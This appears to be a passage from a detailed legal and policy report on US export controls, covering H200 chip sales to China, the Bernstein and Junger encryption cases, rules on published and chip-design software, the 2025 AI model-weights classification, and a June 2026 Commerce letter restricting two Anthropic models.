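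On July 14, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia's accounts support his statement. Shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, made up less than 1 percent of data-center revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26 (Nvidia, 2026). That would be less than $890 million.

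China then began allowing limited deliveries under its own import licenses, as James reported in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25. The company did not say how much of this came from the H200, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out.

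Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval, according to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Judging by server prices in the article, that many chips would be worth more than $11 billion even at half the price buyers were paying a year earlier. Either the estimate is too high, or Nvidia had not recorded most of these chips as sales to China.

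Chinese demand for Nvidia chips continued. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

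On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* in The Straits Times. The company had removed Huang the week before, and the US government had announced tighter chip controls on November 16.

Two days later, Mast's committee published licensing data that the 2018 Act normally keeps confidential. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale to China of 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to sell there, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reported that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000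 chips it wanted, while Tencent received approval for all 150,000. BIS had refused or not yet approved most of the requested chips, although Kessler had pressed staff to work faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

About 31 percent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which were by then on a Pentagon list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reported that only Tencent was on the list when the Commerce Department approved the sales. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the department had done a serious security review. The department replied that it was following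 the January rule, which added significant security requirements. That rule excludes military users as the EAR define them and does not mention the Pentagon's list, so BIS could approve a sale to Tencent without breaking its own conditions.

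## Software before AI models: encryption and chip design

The H200 is a physical product, so BIS could require a laboratory to test it before export. Software is also an item under the 2018 Act, but anyone with a copy can make another and send it abroad in seconds, and programmers publish some of it to explain their ideas. In the 1990s this led to a long dispute over encryption, which makes a message readable only to someone with the right key. The dispute produced two appeals court opinions on whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits export controls.

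### Commercial encryption moves to the Commerce list

Until 1996, the State Department licensed most encryption exports as munitions. US intelligence agencies depend partly on intercepting foreign communications, and officials feared that better encryption would let foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers hide theirs. But civilians increasingly used encryption to protect their data. Clinton (1996) cited this civilian use and the market's value to the US economy as reasons for moving commercial encryption to the Commerce Department.

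President Clinton ordered the transfer of nonmilitary encryption items from State to Commerce control on November 15, 1996. The 1979 Act had lapsed, so he acted under IEEPA, as he reported in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (Clinton, 1996). The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all cryptographic items from the munitions list on December 30, except those specifically designed or adapted for military use. Commerce took control of the removed items the same day. BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration (1998), described the new rules as combined national security and foreign policy controls.

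The 1979 Act defined technology to include software. In the 1996 order, the White House excluded encryption software from this definition and told officials to control it for its "functional capacity" rather than for any information it might contain. This let the government argue that it was regulating a tool for hiding messages rather than ideas about how to hide them.

Commerce treated encryption software more strictly than other software. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes the main differences:

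- Posting encryption software on a website that people abroad could reach counted as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads.
- The exclusions for publicly available software, fundamental research and teaching did not apply, and neither did the de minimis rule.
- A book containing encryption source code was outside the EAR, but a floppy disk or CD with the same code was not. Commerce also reserved the right to restrict printed code that readers could easily scan.

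Reviewers decided case by case whether an export was consistent with US national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court.

### Bernstein v. Department of Justice

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He built it around a one-way hash function, which converts data into a short output from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The government controlled exports of encryption but not of hash functions. Bernstein considered this distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily someone could turn a hash function into an encryption program.

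Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish Snuffle's source code, a paper about the program, or instructions in English for writing it. The department said he needed one for all three. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said its restriction did not apply to the paper. Judge Marilyn Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled for him in 1996 and, after he extended his challenge to the Commerce rules, again in 1997.

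On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote the opinion, first considered whether encryption source code was expression. Bernstein's evidence showed that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations, to state a method precisely and let colleagues test it. The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The panel disagreed because a program called a compiler must translate source code before a computer can run it. It also held that a text does not lose constitutional protection just because it has a practical function.

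The panel then considered the license requirement. A rule that makes people get official permission before they speak is a "prior restraint," which courts presume invalid. At a minimum, the government must decide within a short, fixed period and allow prompt court review. The encryption rules provided neither safeguard, and the panel found that they gave officials "boundless discretion," so it held them unconstitutional.

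The holding was narrower than its reputation suggests. The panel expressly left several questions open:

- It did not hold that all software is expressive. "Much of it surely is not," Fletcher wrote.
- It expressed no view on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any.
- It did not decide whether the controls targeted the content of speech, which would have required the government to meet the strictest constitutional test.
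- It did not consider whether an immediate danger to national security could justify a prior restraint, because the government had not argued that Snuffle posed one.

Patel's declaration protected Bernstein's publishing of encryption software and "related devices and technology," although the case was mainly about source code. The panel left the declaration in place because the EAR regulated commodities, software and technology together as "items," and separating them would have meant rewriting the regulations line by line. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) identified this decision as one of the panel's two holdings.

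Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas, but argued that most people who export it want to supply a working tool. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to his own work, not on behalf of others who might want to publish encryption code. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but saw some merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

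The decision lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, according to its order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, although lawyers can still cite its reasoning. The government changed the rules before the larger panel could hear the case, and on April 11, 2000, the court sent the case back to Patel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

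### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Commerce decided that four of the five programs he submitted fell under ECCN 5D002, the entry for encryption software. It allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said he would need a license for an electronic copy if the text included 5D002 software.

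The district court ruled against Junger because it thought the functional side of source code outweighed the expressive side. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* on April 4, 2000. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. This holding covers source code generally, while the Ninth Circuit's had concerned encryption.

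The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional. It said courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the regulation would reduce it "in a direct and material way." The record did not settle either point. Because Commerce had just amended the rules, the court sent the case back to the district court to decide whether Junger could still challenge them as a whole.

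*Junger* is still precedent in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. An exporter can cite it to argue that source code is speech, but it does not establish that requiring a license for source code is invalid. Neither appeals court ruled on object code.

### The relaxation of 2000

The government gave up most of the control voluntarily. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any encryption product to individuals, companies and other non-government users, and of retail products to governments as well. That October, Commerce relaxed the de minimis rule for some retail encryption software and source code. The Federal Register (2000) describes this change as serving electronic commerce, law enforcement, national security and privacy. The court cases probably contributed to these changes, but so did commercial demand, which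 Clinton had already cited in 1996.

Bernstein considered the new rules too burdensome and continued his case. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer said the government did not want researchers at conferences to email it every time they changed an algorithm, and that commercial book publishers did not need licenses. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the revised rules were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein 2003) reports that she relied on the government's assurances and said Bernstein could return if the government made "a concrete threat of enforcement." The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes the ruling as a finding that he lacked standing to sue.

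The government has kept its original argument in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* states that the software is controlled because of its capacity to encrypt, "not because of any informational or theoretical value." Exports to every country except Canada still require a license in principle, but most encryption products qualify for a license exception.

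### Published software

Most openly released software is outside the EAR. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology is published if its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Posting it on a public website, putting it in a public library or distributing it without limit at an open conference is enough. So is submitting a manuscript or algorithm to a journal with the intention of making it public if the journal accepts it.

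The important condition for publication is that recipients can pass the material on. If a company lets anyone download a program for free but forbids them to share copies, the program is probably not published. An earlier version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also required general distribution for free or for no more than the cost of copying and distribution. The current text has no price limit and allows for subscriptions that anyone can buy. The same conditions apply to an AI model whose developer posts its weights for anyone to download.

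BIS has made two exceptions based on what the software does. Published encryption software in 5D002 stays subject to the EAR unless it meets additional conditions. Publicly available source code normally meets them without notice to the government, but if the code uses non-standard cryptography, its author must send BIS and another government office the web address or a copy. Published object code is exempt only if the corresponding source code also meets the conditions, so a developer who gives away an encryption program but keeps its source code secret does not qualify.

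The second exception, which BIS added in 2020, covers files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver. These files remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS can therefore narrow the exclusion by amending its own regulations, and anyone who wants to stop it would probably have to rely on the First Amendment.

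### Source code and object code

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats source code and object code alike when someone sends them out of the United States. Of the two, only source code counts as a "deemed export" when someone releases it to a foreign person inside the country. If a software company in Texas hires an Indian programmer on a work visa, it can let her run the compiled program without making a deemed export, but it may need a license to show her the source code, which reveals more about how the software works.

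Encryption software has its own definition of export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* covers a transfer inside the United States only if it goes to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate. Under this wording, the company could show the Indian programmer encryption source code without making a deemed export. The definition is broader online, where making controlled encryption software available for download abroad can count as an export even before anyone downloads it.

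An American company could post a controlled program openly, sell it as a download or run it on its own server in Texas. The table shows how the rules apply in each case to ordinary software and to encryption software in 5D002.

| How users get the program | Ordinary controlled software | Encryption software in 5D002 |
|---|---|---|
| The company posts the source code and compiled program for anyone to copy | Published, so outside the EAR | Outside the EAR, but non-standard cryptography requires a notice |
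| The company sells a download and forbids buyers to share it | Subject to the EAR; a download abroad is an export | Subject to the EAR; offering it for download abroad can itself be an export |
| Customers abroad use the program on the company's server | Probably no export of the program | Probably no export of the program |

The company needs to classify the paid download and check whether the buyer's country requires a license. If buyers could share copies freely, an ordinary program might count as published despite its price. Under a note to the Bureau of Industry and Security's encryption license exception, a mass-market encryption program would stay subject to the EAR until the company had completed the classification steps. For more sensitive encryption downloads, adequate precautions include checking for foreign government internet addresses and requiring each recipient to acknowledge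 the export rules.

Software used remotely on a server is the hardest case. If a customer in Shanghai sends a request to a program in Texas and receives an answer, the company has not shipped or transmitted the program or released its source code. The answer could still be an export if it contained controlled technology, such as instructions for making an advanced chip. Moving the program to a server in Germany would normally be an export. The US government nevertheless used an export control directive in June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's AI models, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*.

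### Chip-design software

The companies that make the leading chip-design tools sell them under licenses that restrict copying, so the exclusion for published software does not cover them. Chip designers use these tools, called electronic computer-aided design (ECAD) software, to turn a description of what a circuit should do into the detailed layout that a factory needs. A modern chip has billions of transistors, so nobody can lay one out by hand.

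In August 2022, BIS created ECCN 3D006 for ECAD software specially designed to develop chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel that carries it. This reduces leakage and lets manufacturers make transistors smaller. The entry covers tools that produce a chip's layout or optimize its power use or timing.

BIS had aimed the control at the next generation of chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 use older, fin-shaped transistors, so a Chinese company did not need 3D006 software to design something similar. It could usually keep buying ordinary ECAD tools from American suppliers. The 2022 and 2023 chip controls could still apply when the company tried to have a foreign factory make the chip.

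In December 2024, BIS also required a license for ECAD software and software that simulates how transistors work, if the exporter knew that the customer would use it to design advanced chips for production in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This end-use control could cover tools outside 3D006.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also clarified how it classifies software keys, the codes that unlock a program or renew the right to use it. A key now has the same classification as the software it unlocks, and a key for hardware has the classification of the related software. BIS mentioned keys for ECAD tools, which customers often license for a limited period.

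Expiring software keys give BIS some control over software that has already left the United States. A design company in Shanghai may have a complete copy of a program, but the copy is useless if its key expires and the supplier cannot get an export license to send a new one. The control does not work if the program needs no key or the customer can disable the check.

In late May 2025, BIS imposed a much broader restriction. It sent letters telling the three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, that they needed licenses to supply design software to China. Cadence disclosed that its letter covered software and technology in ECCNs 3D991 and 3E991, which BIS normally controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. The letters therefore restricted ordinary design tools that the companies could previously sell to most Chinese customers without a license.

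Because these three companies dominated the market, BIS could cut off most of China's supply of advanced design tools by writing to them alone. It withdrew the letters on July 2, after the United States and China agreed on trade terms that included Chinese exports of rare earths. BIS had clear authority to require licenses by letter, since selling a download or a key abroad is an export. Whether the letters served a lasting security purpose is less clear, given how quickly the government dropped them. No court ruled on whether using them in trade negotiations was consistent with the policies in section 4811.

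### Software for analyzing satellite images

BIS had already used a temporary classification, the 0Y521 series, to control one application of machine learning. The series is for items that BIS wants to restrict before it has a suitable permanent entry. The Y stands for the product group, so software goes in 0D521. BIS can add an item quickly and require a license for every destination except Canada. The classification lasts for a year unless BIS extends it, and the item becomes EAR99 if BIS does not move it to another entry before it expires.

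In January 2020, BIS put certain software for analyzing satellite and other geospatial imagery in 0D521. The software had to be specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model that learns to recognize patterns in images. It also had to do four things:

- provide a graphical interface in which the user could mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house
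- adjust the examples for differences in scale, color and rotation
- train the network to detect the object
- use the trained network to find the object in other images

An intelligence agency could use such a program to search large areas for missile launchers, and a city could use it to count houses. BIS required a license in both cases, but only if the software met every part of the description. The entry did not cover a general-purpose program for training neural networks or a specialized one without the graphical interface. Anyone could also build a similar system with published machine-learning software, which was not subject to the EAR.

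The narrow definition limited the cost to business but also made the control easy to avoid. BIS extended the temporary classification by a year in January 2021 and again in January 2022. The software does not appear to have received its own permanent entry.

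## The model-weights classification of 2025

In January 2025, BIS tried to extend export controls beyond software for training neural networks. Its AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091 to cover the weights of the most advanced AI models. BIS never enforced the entry and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

An AI model has an architecture, which sets out the calculations, and weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the calculations give useful results. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why BIS chose to control the weights. Architectures are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, but an untrained model's output is meaningless, and training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips and several months. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights can skip the training.

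### Weights as technology

The E in 4E091 stands for technology, although the same rule describes AI models as "software programs." BIS did not explain the choice when it presented the control, but the EAR's definitions support it. A file of weights is a set of numbers that a program uses, not a program itself. It fits the definition of technology better, since nobody can use a model without the information in its weights. The fit is imperfect because technology entries usually relate to a product elsewhere on the list, as 4E001 does to 4A090 computers, and BIS created no entry for the models themselves.

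The classification mattered most for foreign staff in the United States. Releasing controlled technology to them is a deemed export, but showing them object code is not. BIS therefore exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at a Californian AI company could work with the weights without a license under this exemption, but a visiting Chinese researcher might need one.

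BIS cited sections 4812 and 4813 of the 2018 Act, which cover items, including technology, as its authority. It did not cite section 4817, the special process for emerging technologies. The rule's authority lines still listed the 1979 Act's chapter of the U.S. Code, though only the chapter's three sanctions sections remain.

### Counting training operations

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and preparing data. BIS illustrated it with a simple network:

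**Training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of data points**

Each data point passes forward through the network, which takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then computes how to adjust the weights, which takes four more operations per weight. In a language model, a data point is a token, which is a word or part of one. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model would be controlled.

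A developer might try to stay below the threshold by training a model on the output of another one. If more than 10 percent of the operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating that data and, if that model's weights were unpublished, the operations spent training it. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a new model, a fifth of them on unpublished data from an older model that took 5 × 10²⁵ to train and whose weights are also unpublished. The total is at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the new model is controlled.

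### Published models and their descendants

4E091 did not cover published weights, in line with the EAR's general exclusion for published technology. BIS also wanted to exclude closed models that were weaker than the best published model, because nobody would have a reason to steal them.

The text of this second exclusion set a threshold based on training operations. BIS would identify the most capable published model, using a range of common benchmarks, and estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train an equally capable model. A closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate was not controlled. An exporter could classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS to classify it.

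Companies often download a published model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. The new weights stayed outside 4E091 if the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the open-model figure, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first number as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulatory text has 2.5 × 10²⁵.) The percentage would have mattered only once the open-model figure rose above 10²⁶.

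Suppose the open-model figure is 2 × 10²⁶. The allowance for further training is then 25 percent of that, or 5 × 10²⁵.

| Unpublished weights | Training operations | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Open model with light further training | 1.6 × 10²⁶ + 4.5 × 10²⁵ = 2.05 × 10²⁶ | No, it exceeds the open-model figure, but the extra training is within the allowance |
| Open model with heavy further training | 1.6 × 10²⁶ + 6 × 10²⁵ = 2.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes, it exceeds both the allowance and the open-model figure |
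| New closed model | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No, it is below the open-model figure |
| Larger new closed model | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The allowance did not depend on how much training the original open model had received. If it had depended on that, the lightly trained model would have been allowed only 4 × 10²⁵ extra operations and would have been controlled.

The smaller closed model would have needed a license in January 2025. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time, so the second exclusion had no practical effect. The exclusion would have loosened the control automatically as matching open models took more computing power. The 1979 Act's foreign availability test served a similar purpose but was not automatic.

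However, the rule's text did not always match BIS's stated aim. Suppose someone publishes an excellent model that took only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train with published methods. The open-model figure could then stay below 10²⁶. An American company that had used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a worse model would still need a license to export it, even though anyone could download the better one.

### Weights trained abroad

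BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, in section 734.9(l). Weights that met the 4E091 threshold were subject to the EAR if a company produced them outside the United States with chips or servers that were subject to the EAR under the advanced computing entries. BIS treated a data center as a "plant" that produces weights, and the chips and servers in it as the plant's "major components."

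For example, a French company might train a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia H100s in Norway. The chips are subject to the EAR even though a foundry in Taiwan made them, so the weights would be too. If the company then sent the weights to Brazil, the transfer would be a reexport under US law, even if no American took part and the file never passed through the United States.

The weights remained subject to the rule even after further training on uncontrolled chips or after quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. Whether the French company needed a license depended on who received the weights.

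### Who could receive weights and chips

The license requirement for weights applied to every country, but a new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, covered recipients in 18 places, including Canada, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and several European Union countries, unless they or their ultimate parent were headquartered elsewhere. Companies headquartered in those places or the United States could also store weights in most other countries, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The facility storing the weights had to meet specified security conditions.

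Other recipients faced a presumption of denial. An American developer could therefore store its model's weights in its own secure data center in Brazil, but would probably not get a license to give them to a Brazilian bank. It could still sell the bank access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. The rule put no new restrictions on such access.

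For chips, the rule divided the world into three tiers. Companies from the United States and the same 18 places could generally receive the most powerful chips in those places without a license after certifying how they would use them. BIS continued to presume denial for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. In the middle tier, BIS would presume approval until a country reached a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and deny applications after that. A buyer there could also receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and data-center operators that BIS had vetted could receive far more.

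### From non-enforcement to rescission

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, five days before President Trump took office. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Many people mistook the announcement for the rescission itself. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, said that BIS had "rescinded" the rule, and Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported the same. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) said more accurately that the Commerce Department had "signaled its intention" to rescind it.

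The department's wording contributed to the confusion. GAO found that the web version of the department's press release said it had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the project as rescinding "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and replacing it with a simpler framework. BIS withdrew the draft in March. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that the draft would have based license conditions on the buyer's planned computing capacity and required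 foreign owners of the largest clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure.

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in its rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." ECCN 4E091 had been in the regulations for 22 months, 18 of them after BIS promised not to enforce it.

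The control on model weights had little to do with the 2025 decision to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent, BIS said the rule would burden industry, stifle innovation and offend countries it relegated to "second-tier" status. These objections were mostly about the worldwide chip licenses and the country tiers. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that several prominent American technology companies had criticized the rule, while other AI companies supported it.

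### Arguments over controlling weights

BIS argued mainly that a single leak could be permanent. A thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once, whereas a smuggler has to move chips physically and can use each one in only one place. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with tasks such as making biological weapons. BIS concluded that it had to scrutinize every proposed transfer.

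A license requirement does not directly stop theft, though, because hackers who steal weights are already breaking the law and would not apply for a license. The control could reduce theft indirectly by limiting the number of copies abroad and requiring better security where they were stored. But its storage conditions applied only outside the United States, and American developers keep many of their models domestically. BIS also acknowledged that developers already guarded their most advanced closed weights closely. The rule would therefore have burdened them little, but it would also have changed little unless their commercial interests began to favor wider distribution.

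#### Training compute as a proxy

BIS used the number of training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing evidence that more computing power produces better models when the architecture stays the same. Developers also choose that number before training begins, so they can usually tell in advance whether a model will be controlled. A test for dangerous capabilities would address BIS's concern more directly, but nobody could run it until the model existed, and the result would depend on how well the testers did their work.

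As architectures and training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to catch. A model may also perform better if it uses more computation to produce an answer, and 4E091 did not count that computation. The MTOPS limits on computers had a similar weakness, because they measured theoretical speed rather than actual performance.

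General performance is also an imperfect measure of danger. BIS gave one example of a model that was trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences and could help non-experts make weapons. Such a model may need far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, while a much larger model might be good mainly at writing and translation. The threshold is easier to defend as a way to choose which models to examine first than as a measure of the harm they could do. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

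#### Chinese open-weight models

In January 2025, BIS judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones and that the benefits of publishing open models outweighed the risks. Researchers could study them, and small companies could build products the original developers would not have attempted. Controlling closed weights made sense as long as the closed models were better than those available for free.

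By mid-2026, the classification would have withheld less. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's successor to the AI Safety Institute. In May, the center put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. In July, it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Both estimates concern general performance, so the gap could be larger or smaller for a specific dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

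Six months might still matter if the newest model can find software flaws that older ones miss, since defenders could use the time to fix those flaws. But the rule would also have affected customers who wanted to run a model on their own servers. A Brazilian bank that could not get the weights of the best American model could download a Chinese one, and would then depend less on American suppliers. This drawback grows as the Chinese models improve.

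#### Enforcement

Customs officers cannot inspect a file that a company sends over an encrypted connection. But few companies could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, which requires a large data center, so BIS could concentrate on a small group of developers and their cloud suppliers. That is easier than watching everyone who might resell a chip.

BIS also used the chip controls to enforce the control on weights. Companies receiving chips under the new exception had to promise not to let customers from outside the favored countries rent them to train 4E091 models. BIS told cloud providers to treat such a customer's plan to train a controlled model as a red flag, because the customer might send the finished weights abroad. The provider was supposed to ask about the customer's plans and could share responsibility for a violation. Training in a foreign data center would have been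 harder to police, particularly if its owner didn't depend on American chips.

This use of chip licenses continued after the entry was rescinded. Under the January 2026 policy for the H200, some exporters must verify that customers will not transfer weights to undisclosed users.

#### Speech

Because 4E091 excluded published weights, it avoided the dispute in Bernstein and Junger over publishing encryption code. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer could post its weights worldwide, including in China, without a license, but needed one to send them privately to a company in Brazil. This distinction looks odd as security policy, but it made the rule much easier to defend under the First Amendment.

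Controlling open weights would directly raise the First Amendment question. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are more like object code because a person cannot read them to learn how the model works, and neither appeals court ruled on object code. Researchers share weights so that others can test their results and study the model's behavior, which gives a publisher some argument for protection. Even if a court accepted that argument, the government could try to show that a particular model was dangerous enough to justify restricting it. BIS had said it would keep monitoring open models and might act if the risks increased.

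### The ENFORCE Act

Eight months before BIS issued 4E091, members of Congress from both parties proposed giving the bureau express authority over AI systems. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act in May 2024. The bill would have amended the 2018 Act to allow the government to require licenses for exports of AI systems that threatened national security, and to restrict Americans' work with foreigners on such systems. The committee approved it that month, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting it.

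Later proposals on AI exports concentrated on hardware. The closest parallel is the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on the remote use of controlled technology. WilmerHale notes that before BIS issued its own rule on remote access in November 2026, it had supported the bill, apparently believing that it needed a change in the law.

Opponents of a control on weights could argue that nobody would have proposed the ENFORCE Act if BIS already had the power. This is weak evidence. Legislators often propose bills to remove doubt or push an agency to act, and Congress may let a bill die because it thinks existing law is sufficient. The text of the 2018 Act matters more, and its answer depends on what the government wants to control:

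- **Closed weights sent abroad.** BIS has a good case without a new law, because weights fit the definition of technology and sending them out of the country is an export.
- **Americans' work on foreign models.** The ENFORCE Act would have filled a real gap. Section 4812 covers US persons' activities in only six fields, and AI is not one of them.
- **Published weights.** BIS could amend its own exclusion, as it did for encryption and gun files. But section 4813 keeps IEEPA's protection for informational materials, and a developer could argue that published weights qualify. A new law could settle the statutory question but not the constitutional one.
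- **Access to a hosted model.** The weights stay on the developer's server, so BIS would have to identify some other item that the developer exports or releases to the user.

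## The June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to two hosted AI models by sending a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. It did this without a new law or a new entry on the control list. The letter required a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive either model. Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days. It is still unsettled whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it.

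### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many requests related to cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered a model of this class too disruptive to release to more than a handful of organizations.

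Anthropic received the letter, signed by Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Commerce did not publish it, but Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

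This was an is-informed letter, which takes effect without a public rulemaking. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's note *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

### Two accounts of the danger

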